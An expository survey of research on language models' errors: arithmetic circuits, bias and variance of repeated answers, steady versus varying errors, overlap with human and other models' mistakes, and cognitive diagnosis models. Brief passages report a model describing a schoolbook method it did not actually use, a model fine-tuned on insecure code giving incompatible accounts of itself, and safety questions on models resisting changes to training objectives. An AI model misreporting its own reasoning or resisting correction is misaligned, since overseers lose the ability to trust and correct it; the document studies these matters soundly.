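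Something similar may happen when language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how several models, including GPT-J and Pythia, solved short problems. They found many neurons, each applying a rough rule of thumb. One neuron favoured answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. For 226 − 68, that neuron would leave 31 candidates, and another that favoured answers ending in 8 would narrow them to 158, 168 and 178. Further rules of thumb could then pick out 158.

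When the researchers switched off the neurons for one rule of thumb, accuracy fell more on the problems it applied to than on others. They concluded that the models used neither a single general algorithm nor simple memorisation. Such models are hard to classify as either understanding or imitating. Their neurons respond to features that help determine the right answer, such as the answer's size and last digit, and they work on sums the model has not memorised. But such a model could also have gaps wherever its rules of thumb fail to single out one number. Its errors would then look patchy, and a search for one faulty step like those in children's subtraction would probably fail.

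Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

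Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It could learn the explanation from what people write, but it had to develop its own way of producing the answer. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the account correctly describes how to add. Orey could learn from asking children to work through subtractions with coins and toothpicks because he could watch what they did, but a model's written explanation may be just another answer.

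Researchers can also disagree about evidence from inside a model. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia again in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the models represented numbers as points on a helix, or coil, and argued that the models added by combining rotations, somewhat like moving the hand of a clock. The two accounts may be compatible, because neurons that look like separate rules of thumb could be parts of a larger calculation. But they have different implications for how general the method is and where it might fail.

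More complete access to a model's internals would not necessarily settle such disputes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. Several different algorithms often met the field's usual standards for explaining the same network. Internal evidence, like answers, can therefore fit more than one explanation, but a researcher who can alter a network's parts can rule out explanations that its answers alone would leave open.

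The methods also cover only a small part of what large models do. Anthropic's team traced the computation in a simplified replacement for Claude, which may differ from the original, and got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts. The team also had access to the model's parameters. The leading American companies do not release those of their best models, so most outside researchers still have to work from the answers.

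## Are a model's errors systematic or random?

Someone who can see only a model's answers can look for systematic errors by asking the same question repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times may be following a faulty rule, like a pupil with a subtraction bug, or repeating a falsehood from its training text. If its wrong answers keep changing, it may be guessing or applying a sound method unreliably. Taking the most common of many answers can remove occasional errors, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

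### Other causes of steady and varying errors

A lasting gap in knowledge can produce different wrong answers each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking an open model for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Some of the pupils VanLehn studied likewise had a lasting gap but showed different bugs from one day to the next.

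A model's answers can also vary because of the question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such causes, ambiguity and indifference. A model may interpret an ambiguous question differently on different runs. If it has no preference between two options but has to choose, it may pick either. In one experiment, models had to decide which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

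Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions for which neither excuse seemed plausible, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 given extra training on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

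Consistent answers are also hard to interpret. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested models on 48 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, with the options in three different orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. A model that keeps choosing C may be responding partly to the option's position. The answer key may also be wrong. On one question, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D where the key lists B, and Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

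Even a genuine error doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models made many errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

### Dividing error into bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has a bias. One that reads too high on some days and too low on others has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this distinction to language models. For each question,

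error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then added up both sides over a whole set of questions and calculated

error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

A score of 0 means that all the error is the same across attempts, and a score of 1 means that it all comes from variation between attempts. The team wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose failures resemble industrial accidents.

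The arithmetic is simplest for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software and automated tests check the result. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test in 24 of 30 attempts, or 80%. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.16 / 0.2, or 0.8. For any single test it equals the pass rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p, so a model that usually passes a test has high error-incoherence on it because its failures are exceptions.

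Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. Besides SWE-bench, they used GPQA, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. On GPQA and MMLU, they preceded each question with one of ten sets of example questions and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore reflects changes in the examples as well as the random choice of words. The calculation assumes that every answer key is right, so it would count the effect of a wrong key as bias.

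### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions it took. This could be partly because models reason longer on harder questions, where they were less accurate. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question at the median length and compared the two groups. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

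Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is unsure than a cause of scattered errors.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong forum post, offers another explanation. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the pattern would reflect the questions and be little evidence about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the longer attempts could still justify more answers.

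The results on model size were more mixed. The team sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3, another open model family, showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

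Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. But these networks chose their outputs without a random draw, and the variance came from starting the search at different points. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a model repeats its answer to the same question.

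### Why a better model can score as more incoherent

Graham and colleagues object that the measure can give a high score to a model that hardly ever changes its answer. In the multiple-choice tests of Qwen3, each sample is a single letter, with a probability of 1 for that letter and 0 for the others. The error formula uses logarithms, and the logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the code replaces 0 with a tiny number. Each sample that misses the correct letter then adds the same large penalty to the error, and each sample that misses the most common letter adds that penalty to the variance. The penalties cancel, so error-incoherence for one question is approximately

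(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g),

where p_m is the share of samples that give the most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 28 of 30 samples. Its most common answer is the correct one, so p_m and p_g are both 28/30 and the ratio is 1, the highest possible score. Another model gives the same wrong answer 28 times and the correct one twice, so its ratio is (2/30) / (28/30), or about 0.07. Both models depart from their usual answer in two of 30 samples, but the one that is nearly always right counts as far more incoherent.

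The same thing can happen over a whole test. The table shows two hypothetical models that answer ten questions 30 times each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets right | 4 | 7 |
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers on each of the other two questions | 10 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Departures from its usual answer | 20 | 10 |
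| All wrong answers | 140 | 40 |
| **Error-incoherence** | **0.14** | **0.25** |

The larger model changes its answer half as often as the smaller one, yet it scores higher because it has learned to solve three of the questions that the smaller one always gets wrong. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported rise with model size.

They then applied four other measures to the original data:

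- The entropy of the answers, which is zero when they are all the same and higher when they are more evenly spread.
- How often two samples for the same question disagree.
- How often a sample differs from the model's most common answer.
- How often a model gets a question wrong when it usually gets it right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The result was the same on GPQA.

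These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the table, a quarter of the larger model's wrong answers are to questions it usually answers correctly, compared with a seventh of the smaller model's. Error-incoherence correctly reflects that difference. The four alternatives measure how often a model's answers vary, which tends to fall as the model gets more questions right. They do not show whether its remaining errors are more consistent.

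The team gave a similar defence in replies to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post. They said their measure concerned the make-up of a model's errors, not their number, and conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They also accepted that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. The re-measurement is therefore good reason to reject the idea that larger models answer less consistently, but not to reject the narrower claim about the errors that remain.

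The finding on reasoning length is better supported. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. Accuracy also can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, because those attempts differed little in accuracy.

### How often models repeat an error

A more direct approach is to count steady and varying errors separately. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, testing nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on science and trivia questions. They took each model's most probable answer and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the frequency of their self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

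Steady errors therefore made up a growing share of the total, the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found on the hardest questions. The strict definition of a steady error may explain part of the difference. If a larger model varies less in general, some errors that a smaller model made in 14 of 16 answers will appear in all 16 and count as steady.

Steady errors are common in recent models too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many from professional exams. It also tested them on altered versions of each question, for example paraphrased, translated or with irrelevant text added. When a model's original answer was wrong, its answers to the different versions largely agreed in 60% of cases and were identical in nearly 50%.

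Steady answers were still more reliable than unsteady ones. About 6% of steady answers were wrong, compared with 34% of unsteady ones, based on the counts that Zhang and colleagues report. Most errors were steady only because about 90% of all answers were. A user who trusted every steady answer would therefore usually be right but would miss most of the model's mistakes.

Models also differ in how many errors they make consistently. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models each of 30 questions about contracts 12 times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 questions, and six of those answers were wrong. A Claude Sonnet model did so on 25 questions, and only one of those answers was wrong. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results show that a more consistent model can also repeat more errors.

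### Stable errors from missing definitions

Models make some systematic errors because their input lacks information they need. Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it only once. A system that gives a model a few passages from a long document may leave that definition out. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that this clause covered a similar name that was not on the list, but answered correctly when given the definition.

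To test this under controlled conditions, Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. They redefined some familiar words, kept the usual meanings of others, and invented new words. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about these words without seeing the definitions. The researchers then sampled ten more answers to each question.

| Kind of word | Questions wrong, % | Errors repeated in all ten samples, % | Errors left after a majority vote, % |
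|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a new meaning | 36 | 44 | 65 |
| Invented | 25 | 30 | 58 |
| Familiar, with its usual meaning | 15 | 33 | 43 |

Of the 229 errors, 93 recurred in all ten samples. The redefined words caused more errors than the invented ones, probably because the model fell back on their usual meanings, much as models give the usual answer to an altered riddle. Rarity does not explain the difference, because the invented words were the rarest.

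Neither disagreement between repeated samples nor the model's stated confidence exposed the errors on redefined words. Wu and Xiao paired wrong answers with right ones at random and checked how often the wrong answer looked less certain. It did in 56% of pairs when they measured disagreement between samples and in 46% when they used stated confidence, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence did better on invented words, at 72%. This may be because an unfamiliar word is a cue that information is missing, which a familiar word with a new meaning doesn't provide.

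Supplying the original definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%, correcting 209 of the 229 errors and turning only six right answers into wrong ones. Having more text does not alone explain the gain, because when the model wrote its own explanation of each word without seeing the source, it corrected 86 errors but introduced 79.

These errors were systematic, but they are poor evidence that the model misunderstood anything. The model had not seen the definition of "Trademarks", and a person who saw only the clause about reporting might also assume that the word had its ordinary meaning. Most of the errors disappeared when the model got the definition, which is better evidence of their cause than the fact that they recurred.

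In real contracts, definitions helped less. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 questions wrong without them. With them, it corrected 163 of those errors but missed 83 questions it had previously answered correctly. Flawed questions may account for some of the remaining errors. A model drafted the questions and answer keys, and when one of the researchers checked nine contract questions against their sources, six were invalid or lacked enough support. Most of the nine were probably doubtful cases to begin with, so the overall rate of flaws is likely lower. On a separate set of 671 contract questions about the definitions themselves, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

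## Do models make the same mistakes as people and as each other?

An error that a model makes every time may be unique to that model or shared with other models and people. If models tended to err where people do, examiners could rely more on human exams to test them, because the questions would expose the misunderstandings that models are likely to have. Two solvers can make the same mistakes without thinking alike. The overlap may be due to chance, to some questions being harder than others, or to the solvers having learned from the same sources.

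### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two solvers who are nearly always right will agree on most items even if they work in completely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency, or κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means they agree as often as independent solvers would, and a κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

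Suppose two solvers each get 90 out of 100 items right. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they agree on 90 items, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Each solver makes ten errors, and they share five of them, compared with an average of one expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ is easy to interpret when two solvers are equally accurate. If one copied 44% of its results from the other and produced the rest independently, we would expect a κ of 0.44. When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' tests, people averaged 75% and image-recognition networks 54%. Even if the networks had failed on every image that people failed on, κ would have been only about 0.56.

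Two solvers can have a high κ and still use different methods. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two programs that sort a list in different ways but always produce the same output. A low κ is better evidence that the methods differ, provided that the errors are not mostly random slips and both solvers had the same information.

### Image networks and people

The original study compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks. One test used 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71, so the two networks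 failed on largely the same images.

The gap has since narrowed. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages for a later benchmark of distorted images.

| Solver | κ with people | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP, with blurred images | 0.37 | 72 |

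Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to recognise objects. It shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images for OpenCLIP, an ordinary recognition model, its errors matched people's more closely than Imagen's did, without any further training. The human eye also loses fine detail when it sees an image as briefly as people did in these tests. Part of the gap between people and networks therefore came from the detail available to each. Some had attributed the similarity between Imagen's errors and people's to its having learned to generate images, but that similarity was poor evidence about how Imagen worked.

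Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of this comparison, with 52 networks, and confirmed that people agreed more with each other than with the networks. Many of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable. Even with 400 images, the uncertainty around a single κ can span about 0.2, so they recommend using at least 1,000 images. People also tend to be closer in accuracy to each other than to a network, and this alone allows a higher κ between them.

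That last problem is growing as models improve. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models now match or outperform people on distorted images. Wolff and colleagues point out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. So a low κ can mean that a model has stopped making the mistakes people make, which is no reason to doubt that it understands the task.

The answer also depends on whether we compare which images people and models get wrong or which wrong answers they give. In Xu, Dickens and colleagues' *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people still agreed with each other more than with any model about which images were hard. But on moderately distorted images, several models came close to people in how often they chose the same wrong category.

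### Wrong answers that students choose

Students' answers to multiple-choice questions allow a similar comparison for language models. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas, each answered by at least 50 students. They tested Qwen and Llama models of various sizes in two ways. In the first, the prompt included all the options, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each label, A to D. In the second, the prompt included only the question, and they measured the probability the model gave to the wording of each answer.

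For the five models with tabulated figures, the probabilities that models gave to wrong answer labels correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose those answers. The correlation was only 0.13 to 0.18 when the probabilities were for the answers' wording. When a model chose a wrong answer by label, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% by wording. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match the students' most common one a third of the time.

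Chance is a low standard, however, and students don't all make the same mistake either, so a model should also be compared with students who err. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so only 46% of those who err choose the most common one. The study's scores suggest that the figure for the real questions was slightly over half. If so, a model that chose a wrong label was about as likely as a student who erred to pick the students' most common wrong answer.

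This considerable overlap doesn't show that models and students share misconceptions. Test writers try to make distractors attractive, but some distractors are more convincing than others. A solver that can always rule out the weakest of the three, but guesses between the other two whenever it errs, will pick the students' most common wrong answer in half of its errors without having any particular false belief.

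Liu and colleagues suggest that labels produced more overlap with students' errors than wording did because students also compare the options side by side. That is plausible, but the probability a model assigns to an option's wording depends partly on how common the phrase is, which may have little to do with whether it answers the question. A model's preference for certain letters could also distort the label results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options for 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, followed the letter rather than the question. But this pattern depended on one small Llama model. Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model of the same size, and its errors overlapped least with students', so letter preference probably explains little of their result.

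Questions like those in the Force Concept Inventory would provide a stronger test, because their wrong answers express known misconceptions about physics. If a model chose answers expressing the same misconception in question after question, attractive wording would be a less likely explanation for its errors.

A model may choose the same wrong answers as students but be unable to predict, when asked, which wrong answers students will choose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote distractors that were mathematically valid but often failed to anticipate students' actual mistakes.

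### Wrong answers that models share

Models also share many wrong answers with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models on two public leaderboards gave the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, which had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

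The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure based on the probabilities a model gives to all the options. Ordinary error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different. It also ignores how close a model came to choosing another option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same.

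Goel and colleagues keep the formula for κ but define observed agreement as the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer according to its probabilities. In this example, observed agreement is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.50. It would be close to 0 for two models that were nearly certain of opposite answers. Expected agreement also changes, because two independent models that are both wrong will sometimes choose different wrong options. With four options and an average probability of 90% on the right answer, expected agreement falls from 0.82 to about 0.813.

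Recent models share errors too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They report that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%. A question that two models missed would average 67% even if both chose at random among three wrong options.

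A majority vote gives clearer evidence that the models' errors overlap. The models averaged 75% correct, so if they had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. It was right on 84%, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Some of the common errors that Manrique and colleagues call "shared misconceptions" may have other causes. They reviewed the ten hardest questions and found that two referred to a document the models had not received. Another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. One question was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Any solver might fail such questions, whatever it understood about Colombian law.

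### Errors in the answer key

Flawed questions can make models look more alike than they are. If two models knew every answer on a test whose key was wrong for 5% of the questions, both would score 95% and appear to make exactly the same errors, with a κ of 1. The problem gets worse as models improve, because flawed questions account for a larger share of their remaining mistakes. This could explain some of the rise in agreement among more accurate models.

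Wrong answer keys do not seem to be the main cause of shared errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

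### Shared text, difficulty or processing

Models may also make the same mistakes because they learned the same falsehoods from the same text, find the same questions hard, or process questions in similar ways.

Differences in question difficulty alone can make two solvers' errors overlap a good deal. Suppose two solvers get every easy question right and have independent 60% chances on every hard one. If half the questions are easy, each solver will score 80%. If all the questions were equally hard, we would expect the solvers to agree on 68% of them, but they will agree on 76%. Their κ is 0.25, even though their results on the hard questions are independent.

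*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) found this effect in image recognition. It compared 11 very different networks on 50,000 images. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. When the researchers removed those images, κ fell close to 0 for many pairs of networks. This test is partly circular, because they removed images on which the networks agreed. With only two networks, removing every such image would leave only disagreements. The researchers got better evidence by showing people pairs of images and asking which one was easier for the networks. People were right 81% of the time, so they could see much of what was difficult for the networks.

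In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made a similar adjustment for language models, using the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied. They estimated how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong option was, then checked whether models still agreed more than expected. The excess agreement mostly shrank, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

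This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they will all miss a question about it, and the analysis will classify the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models hardly seemed to share errors until the researchers added other companies' models and estimated difficulty again. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any amount of agreement.

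Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated simply because they are predicting the same events, even if they reason differently. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro suggests that shared training text, similar post-training and similar architecture may be the causes. But the paper calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If one forecaster always said 60% and another always said 40%, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because both would be too low for every event that happened and too high for every event that didn't. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the three models reason similarly.

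Evidence from inside models does not yet distinguish between the explanations either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They examined the models' written answers and also trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true from a model's internal activity. Errors were about as correlated between models for the classifiers (0.28) as for the written answers (0.25), so the overlap does not arise only when a model puts its answer into words. But shared text or difficult claims could affect internal activity as well as answers.

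With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. This is some evidence that a common design or training process matters, but the practical effect was small. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. Models from different families still share much of their training text, so the errors they have in common don't show that they process claims in the same way.

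### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training their own models and varying the training text and the models' design independently. They would also need to give the questions to people who had not read that text. The table shows what results to expect if each explanation is the main reason for shared errors.

| Comparison | Shared text | Shared difficulty | Shared processing |
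|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different text | Overlap falls | Overlap remains | Overlap remains |
| Different designs, same text | Overlap remains | Overlap remains | Overlap falls |
| Models and people who have not read the text | Little overlap | High overlap | Little overlap, unless people use a similar process |

The text could describe invented subjects, so that no model or person would already know the answers. Researchers could add a falsehood to some models' training text and leave it out of others'. Krestnikov's experiments show that small models can learn a false rule this way. If models of different designs chose the wrong option matching the falsehood only when they had been trained on it, the shared error would have come from the text. The models should also answer each question several times, with the options in different orders, to separate stable errors from slips and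 from a bias toward certain option letters.

Meding and colleagues ran part of such a comparison with image networks. They changed the architecture, the training method and the sample of training images, and κ stayed at around 0.7. This suggests that the shared errors come from the difficulty of the images rather than from a particular network design. But the samples all came from the same collection, so the networks could still have learned the same misleading regularities. An equivalent test for language models would need training texts that contain different errors, not just different pages.

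## Can a model's missing skills be inferred from its answers?

Ana's missing skill was easy to spot because eight of her subtractions needed borrowing and the other twelve did not. On most tests, a question requires several skills, so a wrong answer could come from lacking any one of them. Test designers handle this with diagnostic classification models, also called cognitive diagnosis models, which infer from right and wrong answers which skills a solver has. Researchers have begun to apply them to language models, partly because public leaderboards now hold thousands of models' answers to the same questions.

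### From rule space to DINA

In the early 1980s Kikumi Tatsuoka developed the rule space method to find out which rules pupils were following in arithmetic. She listed the skills each question required and worked out the pattern of right and wrong answers that each combination of skills should produce. Pupils make slips, so few match one of these ideal patterns exactly. Tatsuoka therefore gave every pattern two coordinates, one for overall ability and one for how unusual the pattern was at that level of ability, and matched each pupil to the nearest ideal pattern.

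Her table of required skills, the Q-matrix, outlasted the rest of the method. It has a row for each question and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the question requires the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. Most later methods start from a Q-matrix. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis*, call it a significant milestone.

The best-known of these is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a solver needs every skill the question requires. The noise is of two kinds. The slip, s, is the probability that a solver with all the required skills still gets the question wrong, and the guess, g, is the probability that a solver who lacks at least one of them gets it right. The probability of a right answer is

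P(right) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η),

where η is 1 if the solver has every required skill and 0 otherwise. So it equals 1 − s in the first case and g in the second.

In this example, a test has three subtractions of fractions. Item A, 3/4 − 1/2, needs a common denominator (skill 1). Item B, 3 1/5 − 1 2/5, needs borrowing from the whole number (skill 2). Item C, 3 1/4 − 1 1/2, needs both. For every item, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, and all four combinations of skills, or profiles, are equally likely before the test. The last two columns show how likely each profile is after two different sets of answers.

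| Profile | Chance of getting A, B, C right | After right, wrong, wrong | After wrong, wrong, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.18 | **0.76** |
| Skill 1 only | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.79** | 0.09 |
| Skill 2 only | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Both skills | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A solver with only skill 1 has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 chance of getting A right and both B and C wrong. The chances of this result for all four profiles add up to 0.729, and dividing 0.576 by 0.729 gives the 0.79. Both solvers scored one out of three, but their diagnoses differ. The second solver's one correct answer, on the question that needed the most skill, counts as a lucky guess because someone with both skills would probably have got A and B right too.

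The diagnosis also depends on the assumption that a solver needs all the skills an item requires. In a related model, DINO, any one of them is enough, as when a question can be solved in two ways. If item C worked like that, a solver with skill 1 should have answered it correctly, so the answers right, wrong, wrong would make "neither skill" the most likely profile, at 0.61, and "skill 1 only" would drop to 0.34. A more general model, Jimmy de la Torre's G-DINA, assumes neither rule and estimates a separate probability of success for each combination of the required skills.

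Results from language models give some reason to want that freedom. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about people trading books that required tracking both events and objects. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. This roughly fits an "and" rule, in which a model needs both skills. Another question involved word counts and a dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill got it right 97% of the time and models with only the Urdu skill 42%, which fits neither DINA nor DINO well.

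### Using the wrong answers themselves

These methods reduce each answer to right or wrong, so they ignore which wrong answer the solver gave. In 2014 Laine Bradshaw and Jonathan Templin proposed a model that uses this information. It describes each student by a single ability score and by which misconceptions the student has, and its Q-matrix links misconceptions to answer options instead of skills to questions. Students with higher ability are more likely to choose the right option, and students with a given misconception are more likely to choose the wrong options that express it.

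Suppose a fifth of physics students believe that throwing a ball upward gives it a force that gradually runs out. These students choose the distractor that matches this belief 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 10% of the time. One such choice raises the probability that a student has the belief from 20% to 64%, and making it on three questions raises the probability to 99%. A student who misses the same three questions by choosing unrelated distractors would get the same score but quite a different diagnosis.

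The main studies of language models' skills score answers only as right or wrong, so they can't detect misconceptions in this way.

### When answers cannot identify a profile

If the fractions test had contained only questions like A and C, no number of answers could distinguish a solver with neither skill from one who can only borrow, because both would have a 20% chance on every question. Questions like B, which need only borrowing, make it possible to tell them apart. But if every solver has either both skills or neither, the answers to A, B and C all follow the same pattern, and we can't infer from them which skill each question needs.

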